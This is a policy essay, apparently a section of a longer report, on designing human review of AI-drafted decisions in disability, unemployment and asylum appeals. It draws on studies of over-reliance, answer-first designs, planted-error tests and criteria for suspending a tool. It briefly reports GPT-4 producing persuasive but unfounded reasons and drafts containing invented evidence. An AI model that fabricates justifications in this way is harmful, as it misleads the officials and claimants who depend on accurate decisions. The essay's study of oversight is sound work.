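A quota would be the most direct way for an expected saving to affect a reviewer's work, but these output figures can't be used to tell how quotas affect quality in disability or asylum cases. An agency with a quota could find out by lowering it for a random group of reviewers, then having a sample of cases from both groups decided again by people who can't see the original decisions.

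### The case for speed

An agency that insisted on perfect review while its queue grew would also harm people, because they would wait longer for decisions. A statement quoted by LBC (2026) describes people stuck in asylum accommodation while they wait for an appeal, unable to work or rebuild their lives. Ortega has a young child and no wages, so even a correct decision could come too late for her to pay her rent.

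A rough calculation with invented figures can compare the two harms. Suppose 1,000 appeals are waiting, no new ones arrive, and ten referees can each issue either 18 careful decisions a week or 36 hurried ones. Careful decisions are right 92 percent of the time and hurried ones 88 percent. Hurrying clears the queue in just under three weeks instead of five and a half, and shortens the average wait by about ten days. It also produces 40 more wrong decisions, or one for roughly every 35 weeks of waiting avoided across all claimants.

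Whether this exchange is a good one depends mainly on what happens to the people who receive wrong decisions. If the agency pays arrears, an eligible claimant who waits eventually gets her money, but one who is wrongly denied may never get it. A wrong refusal of asylum can be far worse than a long wait. People who appeal a wrong decision also join another queue, so waiting falls by less than calculated.

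A tool could also improve review by giving officials more time for the difficult parts of a case. Worledge and colleagues argue this about the Los Angeles court, which they say lacks the capacity to rethink the rules it enforces. Some of its judges, for example, are considering a stricter hearsay rule, which would make manual review more laborious. Time saved on searching for dates and addresses could go toward that extra work. But new claims could take up that time first, since debt buyers may use AI to file more cases.

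More time may also help less when people begin with the AI's account. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), 393 people acted as city council members. They had either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents of varying reliability and write an essay on whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated. Some could use a chatbot that had the documents, either from the start or only near the end, and others had no chatbot. The essays earned points mainly for valid arguments, citations and judgements about which sources to trust.

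| Chatbot access | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third of the session | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| Final third of the session | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |

Twenty extra minutes helped people who started without the chatbot far more than people who had it from the start. In the longer session, people who had the chatbot throughout also remembered less of the documents than those without it. But early access tended to help people who had only 10 minutes, so a tool may be most useful under the time pressure that an agency should be trying to end.

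The participants were members of the public and could question the chatbot, whereas a referee receives a finished draft. In the 30-minute essays, the differences between individual groups were small enough to be due to chance, although the overall pattern was not. Even so, this task is much closer to adjudication than matching faces is. The findings suggest an agency can't assume that time saved by a tool will improve review, even if reviewers keep that time.

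### Signs that checking is giving way

An agency can monitor how backlogs and time targets affect review, mostly with data its software already holds. Each warning sign could have an innocent explanation, so several together are stronger evidence than one.

| Sign | If reviewers are still checking | If checking is giving way | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review minutes by case length | Long files take much longer | Short and long files take about the same time | The reviewer remembers a long hearing well |
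| Substantive edits per draft | Edits keep pace with the tool's known error rate | Edits fall but the error rate doesn't | The reviewer has easier cases than average |
| Documents opened | Reviewers open exhibits the draft doesn't cite | Reviewers open only the draft | The reviewer read the exhibits at the hearing |
| Time of day | Edits are similar in the morning and evening | Edits become rare late in the day | The office schedules simple cases last |
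| Reversals on appeal | The share is steady or falling | More reversals cite overlooked evidence | The appeal body has become stricter |

Review time by case length is much more useful than average review time. If reviewers spend 12 minutes on a 20-page file and 15 minutes on a 200-page file, they are not reading most of the long one, but an average of 13 minutes would not show this.

Longer reviews aren't always better. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who faced higher stakes deliberated longer and also tended to accept more of the AI's wrong recommendations, though the evidence for this increase in over-reliance is weak. A reviewer could also easily spend 30 minutes rereading the draft without looking at the exhibits.

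The agency should count only edits that change a fact, a legal reason, a citation or the outcome. Otherwise, a referee who only tidies the prose will appear to be reviewing carefully. The agency also has to keep measuring the tool's error rate separately, because a fall in edits could mean that the tool has improved rather than that referees are checking less.

Reversals on appeal are the slowest sign to appear, and they cover only the people who appeal. Nevada's Board of Review can also decline some appeals, so a low reversal rate there is weak evidence that referees read the file. But a sudden rise in cases sent back for overlooked evidence would be a serious warning.

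Asking reviewers whether they have enough time is a poor substitute for these measures. Participants in the study by Zhi and colleagues gave their own critical thinking similar ratings regardless of their access to the chatbot, although their essays and their memory of the documents differed considerably. The agency should also start collecting the figures before it launches the tool. Otherwise, it can't tell whether a 12-minute review is shorter than the one claimants used to get.

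## Setting up a review in which the official decides

An agency largely determines the quality of its human review before any official opens a case, by choosing what the tool may propose, when the official sees the proposal and how long she has to check it. No published trial appears to have tested a complete review procedure in administrative cases, so an agency has to build one from experiments that each tested a single design choice, mostly in other fields, and then test it on its own staff.

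The time estimates below use the hypothetical referee from the earlier calculation. Without an AI tool, this referee spends 100 minutes on the evidence in an average appeal, 20 on the law and 60 on writing.

### What the tool may propose

How much the tool should propose depends on the question. If the question is a date or an amount, the referee can check a proposed finding in seconds by opening the linked page. If the question is whom to believe, she can verify almost nothing in a proposed finding, but it can still anchor her judgment. In Elena Ortega's appeal, the tool could list the date Ortega quit, the provisions on changed working hours and every passage that mentions a conversation with her supervisor, but it should leave the referee to decide whether Ortega had good cause to quit.

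AI help with the law seems fairly safe at an early stage. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a randomised study of about 100 law students, some of whom used AI to synthesise legal materials. Their syntheses were 50 to 70 percent better than the other students', and they finished sooner. They also did better on the next task, a legal analysis that everyone wrote without AI. But when all the students used AI to revise their memos, some of the strongest drafts got worse. An agency could reasonably let the tool collect the law before the referee decides, but not let it rewrite a decision she has already written well. The study didn't involve conflicting testimony, so it provides little evidence about early help with the facts.

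A summary doesn't recommend an outcome, but what it leaves out can influence the referee's decision. An agency that limits its tool to summaries therefore still needs the precautions below.

If the agency wants full drafts, the referee can decide the case before the tool writes anything. She enters the outcome, the facts she found and whom she believed, and the tool turns her notes into a written decision, much as Nevada's chief referee writes up the Board of Review's decisions. If the notes take 5 minutes and checking the text takes 15, she saves 40 of her 60 minutes of writing.

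A language model can write plausible reasons for almost any outcome. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 explain another program's predictions about people's incomes and reoffending. GPT-4 had no information about how the program worked, and the program was right about reoffending only 62 percent of the time, but GPT-4 still produced a reason for every feature of every case. A referee with a weak decision could likewise get a persuasive text, and she might not notice that the reasons aren't hers. The agency should therefore instruct the tool to add no facts or reasons beyond those in her notes, and should test whether its output complies.

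### When the reviewer sees it

The idea of making people answer before they see a recommendation predates current language models. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) asked 199 people to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals and replace it. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

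When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion at once chose the right ingredient only 8 percent of the time. The three designs that delayed the suggestion raised this to 27 percent, compared with 49 percent for people without AI. Delay therefore restored a little under half of the lost accuracy. Answering first did no better than the other two designs, so the benefit may have come as much from pausing as from committing to an answer. Participants who liked and trusted the system more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so staff satisfaction is a poor guide to which design to buy.

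Newer results are mixed. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, people gave verdicts in mock legal cases. When the AI was wrong, verdicts given before seeing its assessment fitted the testimony better than those given afterwards. This shows that wrong advice does harm, but not that people keep a good first verdict once they see the advice. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial in which 70 clinicians made diagnoses with a language model. They averaged 85 percent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 percent when it gave it second, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI alone scored 90 percent, so following it was usually wise, and the averages don't measure how the order mattered when it was wrong.

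*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what people do after they have formed a view. It analyses more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. People who were right kept their answer 80 percent of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted them, but people who were wrong adopted the AI's correct answer only 34 percent of the time.

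At these rates, reviewers in the earlier example of 1,000 cases would correct 37 of their 108 avoidable mistakes and give up 18 of the 88 correct answers they had where the tool was wrong. They would decide about 899 cases correctly, compared with 880 unaided and 900 for the tool alone. Having officials answer first therefore protects their independence quite well but wastes much of what a good tool could contribute.

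Berger and colleagues propose that the official and the AI decide separately, with a second person breaking the tie if they disagree. In all ten datasets, this did better than showing people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall, though the researchers tested it by recombining decisions people had already made, not by running it live. It did about 12 points worse when the AI was wrong, because the second person often made the same mistake.

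Tie-breaks take a lot of staff time. They were needed in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. In the example, the official and the tool would disagree in 196 cases. At three hours each, the second decisions would take 588 hours, or about 35 minutes for every case in the office. The agency would get about 910 decisions right if the second officials behaved like the people in the datasets, and about 964 if they were right 88 percent of the time whatever the tool's answer. An agency should try the procedure on closed cases to find out which figure is closer. The second official also shouldn't know which answer came from the tool.

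Asking officials to rate their confidence could reduce the number of second decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 participants gave 206 puzzle answers that initially disagreed with the AI's. They switched to the AI's answer 82 percent of the time when least confident and 36 percent when most confident. The agency could send a colleague only the disagreements in which the official was unsure, because the draft is most likely to change her mind in those cases. This would miss cases in which the official is confident but wrong.

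The form for recording a first view can be short. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes one that hides the AI's output until the professional has recorded a conclusion, the main evidence for it and a confidence level from 0 to 100. The proposal leaves open whether this prevents harmful reliance or makes people stick to their own mistakes.

The referee has to read the evidence before she sees the draft, and that takes 100 minutes. Filling in the form might take another 5, and checking the draft's law and wording perhaps 20. If one draft in ten needs an hour's rewriting, corrections add 6 minutes on average. The total is 131 minutes, so the tool saves 49. This is much less than Nevada's estimates imply, but it doesn't depend on her reading less of the evidence.

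Referees could easily start filling in the form without reviewing the case. A referee who knows that the draft is waiting can type "deny, not credible" in ten seconds and move on. The agency should require each entry to cite at least one page or recording, and compare the time of the entry with the time the referee opened the exhibits. It should also check whether referees' first views match the drafts more closely over time, because this may mean that they have learned to guess what the tool will propose.

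### What appears on the screen

A draft usually comes with an explanation. In the main experiment of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues tested whether explanations help readers by giving 308 people a language model's answers with explanations, links to sources, or both.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Average time on wrong answers |
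|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 53 seconds |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 63 seconds |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 83 seconds |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 86 seconds |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with an answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as an agency would want. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of this protection against wrong answers. However, when the explanation contradicted itself, 30.3 percent of participants avoided the wrong answer, compared with 16.7 percent when it was consistent. Editing out a draft's contradictions before the reviewer sees it could therefore remove one of her better clues that the draft is wrong.

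Participants who were shown sources took about 30 seconds longer when the answer was wrong and 11 seconds longer when it was right. At those rates, a decision with six cited facts would need only one to three extra minutes. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. The sources were web pages that tended to be accurate, so anyone who read them could see that they contradicted a wrong answer. A quote that a tool has selected to support its own finding will rarely contradict that finding. The physicians described earlier resisted wrong advice much less when it carried a citation.

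The output should link each finding to the file, show the best evidence against it, and list the documents the tool couldn't read. Each link should open the whole page so that the reviewer can see what surrounds the quote.

Highlighting is a promising alternative to adding more text. In *Building a Better Lawyer* (2024), Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues gave 206 law students three legal complaints and questions about them. Some students saw a one-sentence AI summary, some saw highlighting on the words in the complaint that had most influenced the model, and others had both or neither. Highlighting cut the time students took by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality. Summaries alone made no difference, and the combination saved less time than highlighting alone.

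The students who saw highlighting also spread their time across the sections of the complaint much as the others did, which suggests that the shading didn't stop them from reading the rest. But the researchers used only documents for which two attorneys had rated the AI's summary as ready to publish, so the trial doesn't show what happens when the model shades the wrong passages. One-sentence summaries are also very different from a page that condenses a 50-page asylum interview.

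Highlighting the relevant text doesn't offset a wrong recommendation either. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public received AI suggestions while judging tutoring decisions. When the AI gave only a wrong label, tutors erred 66 percent of the time and members of the public 76 percent. Adding highlights had no notable effect on these error rates. Highlighting is probably best used without a proposed answer, to help a referee find the passages about Ortega's supervisor.

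In the Home Office's pilot of interview summaries, the designers left out references to the transcript to keep the tool technically simple. Caseworkers complained that they couldn't tell where the information came from. Suppose a summary makes 20 factual claims. If it takes two minutes to find each one in a long transcript, a full check would take 40 minutes, which is more than the 23 minutes the tool reportedly saved in the pilot. If page references cut the time to 20 seconds a claim, the check would take about 7 minutes.

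An agency should be wary of using a program to choose which of an AI's reasons to show an official based on their likely effect on her. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4's reasons didn't significantly improve decisions when people saw all of them. Accuracy improved and over-reliance fell when a program selected a few, based on how earlier participants had reacted. But a program that picks arguments for their effect on the official is steering her, even if it usually steers her well, and a claimant would have good reason to object.

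### Reasons for accepting

In many systems, officials can accept a recommendation with a single click but must write an explanation to reject it. In Nevada, rejecting a recommendation also triggers an investigation. These extra steps give a tired referee with a marginal case a reason, unrelated to the evidence, to accept the recommendation.

The simplest remedy is to ask the referee the same questions whether she accepts or rejects the recommendation. For each finding that the case depends on, she could record the evidence she relied on, the best evidence against her conclusion, and why it didn't persuade her. An entry in Ortega's case might read: "Did not exhaust recourse. Testimony at 14:20. Against: text message, exhibit 6. It asks about childcare but doesn't request a change of shift." To write this, she has to open exhibit 6. A reader may disagree with her about the message but can see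 that she considered it.

A referee who issues 20 decisions a week would spend 80 minutes a week on these entries, at four minutes a case. She might save some of that time later by using the entries as notes for writing the decision. The entries would also help the agency defend a decision in court, where it may have to show that the official considered the evidence.

None of the experiments described here tested recorded reasons on their own, so their benefit is an inference. The main risk is that officials will use stock phrases. If "considered all exhibits, not persuasive" appears in 300 files, the entries don't show that anyone considered the exhibits. The agency should read a sample of entries every month and must not let the tool fill in the form. Officials can also invent reasons after the fact, so their first view should have a time stamp showing that they recorded it before the draft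 appeared.

Once a panel has determined the right answer in a sample of cases, the agency can use officials' recorded first views to measure both over-reliance on the AI and officials' tendency to stick to a mistaken view, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* calls incorrect self-reliance. The two problems need opposite remedies, and the agency can't distinguish them using an override rate.

### Time and performance measures

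AI recommendations can anchor experts even after they have worked through a case unaided. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists who saw the AI's estimates moved their own earlier estimates about halfway towards the AI's on average, whether or not this made them more accurate. Officials who record a first view therefore also need enough time to go back to the evidence when the draft disagrees.

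An agency can set that time by the length of the file. It might allow 10 minutes for the draft and a minute for each page of evidence, so a 20-page file would get half an hour and a 200-page file three and a half hours. These rates are invented, and the agency should replace them with times measured before launch. It should also wait until the tool has passed its first checks before cutting posts or raising targets, because the time will be hard to restore later.

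A performance measure that only counts decisions can still penalise officials for disagreeing with the AI. A referee who works 36 hours a week on 20 decisions has 1.8 hours for each. If she rejects two drafts and each takes an extra hour to replace, she finishes the week more than one decision short, while a colleague who signs both drafts meets the target. A neutral measure would credit the hours spent on corrections and would never rank people by how often they agree or disagree. Setting a minimum number of overrides would be just as bad, since an official could meet it by rejecting good drafts.

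Protected review time tends to disappear when the backlog grows, so any reduction should need approval from someone outside the unit responsible for the backlog. Locking the signature button for a set period is a poor substitute, because a reviewer can leave the screen open and answer email.

### Checks that continue

Reviewers' habits change as they use the system, so passing a test at launch is weak evidence of how well they will review in the second year. Three checks complement one another. Running the system with its recommendations hidden shows what officials decide unaided. Deciding signed cases again, blind to the first decision, finds mistakes in them. Planting errors gives a direct measure of how many errors reviewers catch.

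The agency should first run the tool for a few months with its output hidden from officials, and then keep hiding the output in about 5 percent of cases. If the tool saves 49 minutes a case, hiding it in 50 cases out of 1,000 adds about 41 hours of work. Wang and Baiocchi point out that a disappointing result may be due to how the agency delivers the recommendations rather than to the recommendations themselves. The agency could therefore start by changing how or when it displays them.

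To test how often officials catch errors, the agency takes closed cases whose right outcome it has established and plants a known error in each draft. Suppose officials catch 80 of 100 planted errors. The standard error is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100, or 0.04. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 8 points, so the 95 percent interval is about 72 to 88 percent. If the tool is wrong in 10 percent of live cases and its real errors are as easy to catch as the planted ones, officials will sign about 20 wrong drafts in every 1,000 cases, with a range of 12 to 28.

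Getting the same precision from ordinary cases would take far more work. If the tool is wrong in 10 percent of cases, the agency would have to re-decide 1,000 cases to find about 100 wrong drafts. At three hours per case, this takes 3,000 hours, or nearly two years of one person's time. A test with 100 planted cases takes 300 hours, with two hours of review and one hour of preparation per case.

| Check | What it measures | Cost in the example | Main weakness |
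|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden run in 5 percent of cases | Decisions without the tool | 41 hours per 1,000 cases | Experienced users may have lost skill |
| Blind re-decision of 1,000 cases | Real errors in signed decisions | 3,000 hours | The second official also makes mistakes |
| 100 planted errors | Share of known errors caught | 300 hours | Real errors may be harder to notice |

The last weakness is serious, because an agency can improve its score by planting obvious faults. The agency should instead copy the tool's real mistakes, which a small round of blind re-decision will reveal. The Home Office could have made good use of the faulty summaries that specialists withdrew from its pilot, by adding them to closed cases and checking whether caseworkers noticed the faults.

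The agency should also report results by type of error. Reviewers who score 80 out of 100 could have caught 48 of 50 false quotations but only 32 of 50 missing exhibits, overlooking more than a third of the second type. The test should also include sound drafts, since someone who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

If half the drafts in a test session are faulty, reviewers will also soon become suspicious and search harder than they do at work. Caseworkers who decide from written files can receive unannounced test cases in their normal queue, perhaps one in a hundred, provided the agency has told them that such tests exist. A referee who holds her own hearings would immediately recognise a case she had not heard, so her score will probably overstate how well she catches faulty drafts in her normal work.

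The test is better suited to assessing an office than an individual referee. If 30 referees share 100 planted errors, each sees only three or four. Even a referee who catches 8 out of 10 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 49 to 94 percent. Using individual scores for discipline would be unfair and would teach staff to hunt for test cases.

Planted errors must never reach a claimant. If the agency put one in each of 100 live drafts and reviewers caught 80, it would issue 20 decisions containing deliberate errors. Correcting them afterwards isn't good enough, because someone could lose the list, and a claimant could miss a rent payment or become discouraged before the correction arrives. In Nevada, a claimant has 11 days to appeal, and the courts normally accept the findings of fact. The agency should therefore use closed cases with changed names, in a copy of the system that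 can't send notices or payments. It must also keep the test decisions out of any database that the tool searches, or the false findings could appear in another claimant's draft.

### Notice to the parties and the draft on file

Claimants know facts about their cases that no reviewer can look up. The agency could send both parties the tool's summary of the evidence, without a proposed outcome, and give them a week to correct it. Ortega, for example, would see that her text message was missing. If the agency receives one reply in a quarter of cases, and each takes 10 minutes to read, this step adds an average of 2.5 staff minutes per case and a week's delay.

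Many people will not reply, especially those without a lawyer or with little English, and the referee must not treat silence as agreement. If a week is too long to wait for someone without wages, the agency can send the summary with the signed decision and accept corrections for a short period afterwards. Either way, the notice should say in plain words what the tool did.

The agency should keep the draft exactly as the reviewer first saw it, her initial opinion, and the other records needed to trace a mistake. Storage costs very little. An appeal board could consult these records, and the agency could use them to find every other case with the same fault. Officials may reasonably worry that a lawyer will use each unedited sentence against them, but the same worry applies to a referee's notes, and deleting drafts would mostly keep the agency from learning about its mistakes. The agency should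 keep the records for at least as long as anyone can appeal or ask to reopen the case.

### The objection that oversight makes bad tools acceptable

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, raises a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight that the rules require, yet the rules still let an agency present a flawed tool as safe because an official makes the final decision. In his view, they also shift the blame for the tool's mistakes from the people who chose it to the official who signed the decision. Green would have agencies justify using the tool at all, and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public gives its view.

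One reply is that human review sometimes works. The Colorado child protection teams seem to have made better decisions with a risk score than following the score alone would have produced, and the law students in Los Angeles caught most of the Default Assistant's errors. Unaided officials are not a perfect alternative either, since that court failed to reject any of six seriously defective requests. These cases count against the view that oversight is hopeless, but they don't show that it will work in another agency, so Green's demand for evidence still applies.

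A second reply is to accept that demand. An agency that publishes how many planted errors its reviewers catch has evidence about oversight that most rules don't require. This answers Green's complaint about untested review fairly well, but not his question about whether the agency should use the tool at all. Reviewers might catch 95 percent of planted errors in a system that applies an unlawful credibility test to every asylum claim, because nobody would think to plant that error. A good score could then make the system harder to challenge.

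Green's objection is therefore strongest against rules that require only a human who can reject the tool's recommendations. It is much weaker if the agency has separately justified the tool's purpose and actually stops using the tool when the results are bad.

### Results that should suspend use

The agency should write its criteria down before launch, when nobody yet depends on the savings. The thresholds below are only illustrations.

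1. Reviewers catch too few planted errors. The agency might require the lower end of the 95 percent interval to be at least 70 percent. A score of 80 out of 100 would pass, with a lower end of 72. A score of 8 out of 10 would fail, which gives the agency a reason to run a large enough test. Missing evidence should have its own threshold.
2. Officials decide less accurately with the tool than without it, according to a panel that hasn't seen the output.
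3. Agreement with the tool rises by, say, five points while its measured error rate stays the same.
4. Logs show that reviewers regularly sign before opening the evidence on which the finding depends.
5. A signed decision contains invented evidence, or the tool has applied the wrong law. One such case is enough for a pause, because the same fault may affect hundreds of others.
6. The vendor replaces the model or the law changes. The tool should stay off for the affected cases until it has passed the tests again.

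Someone who isn't responsible for the backlog should have the power to suspend the tool. The office also needs enough staff who can still decide cases without it, because otherwise managers will find reasons to keep it running even when it is failing. Hiding the tool's output in some cases helps staff stay in practice.

Switching the tool off protects only future claimants. The agency should also use the stored drafts to find the decisions the fault could have affected, starting with refusals, and reopen them without waiting for people like Ortega to appeal.
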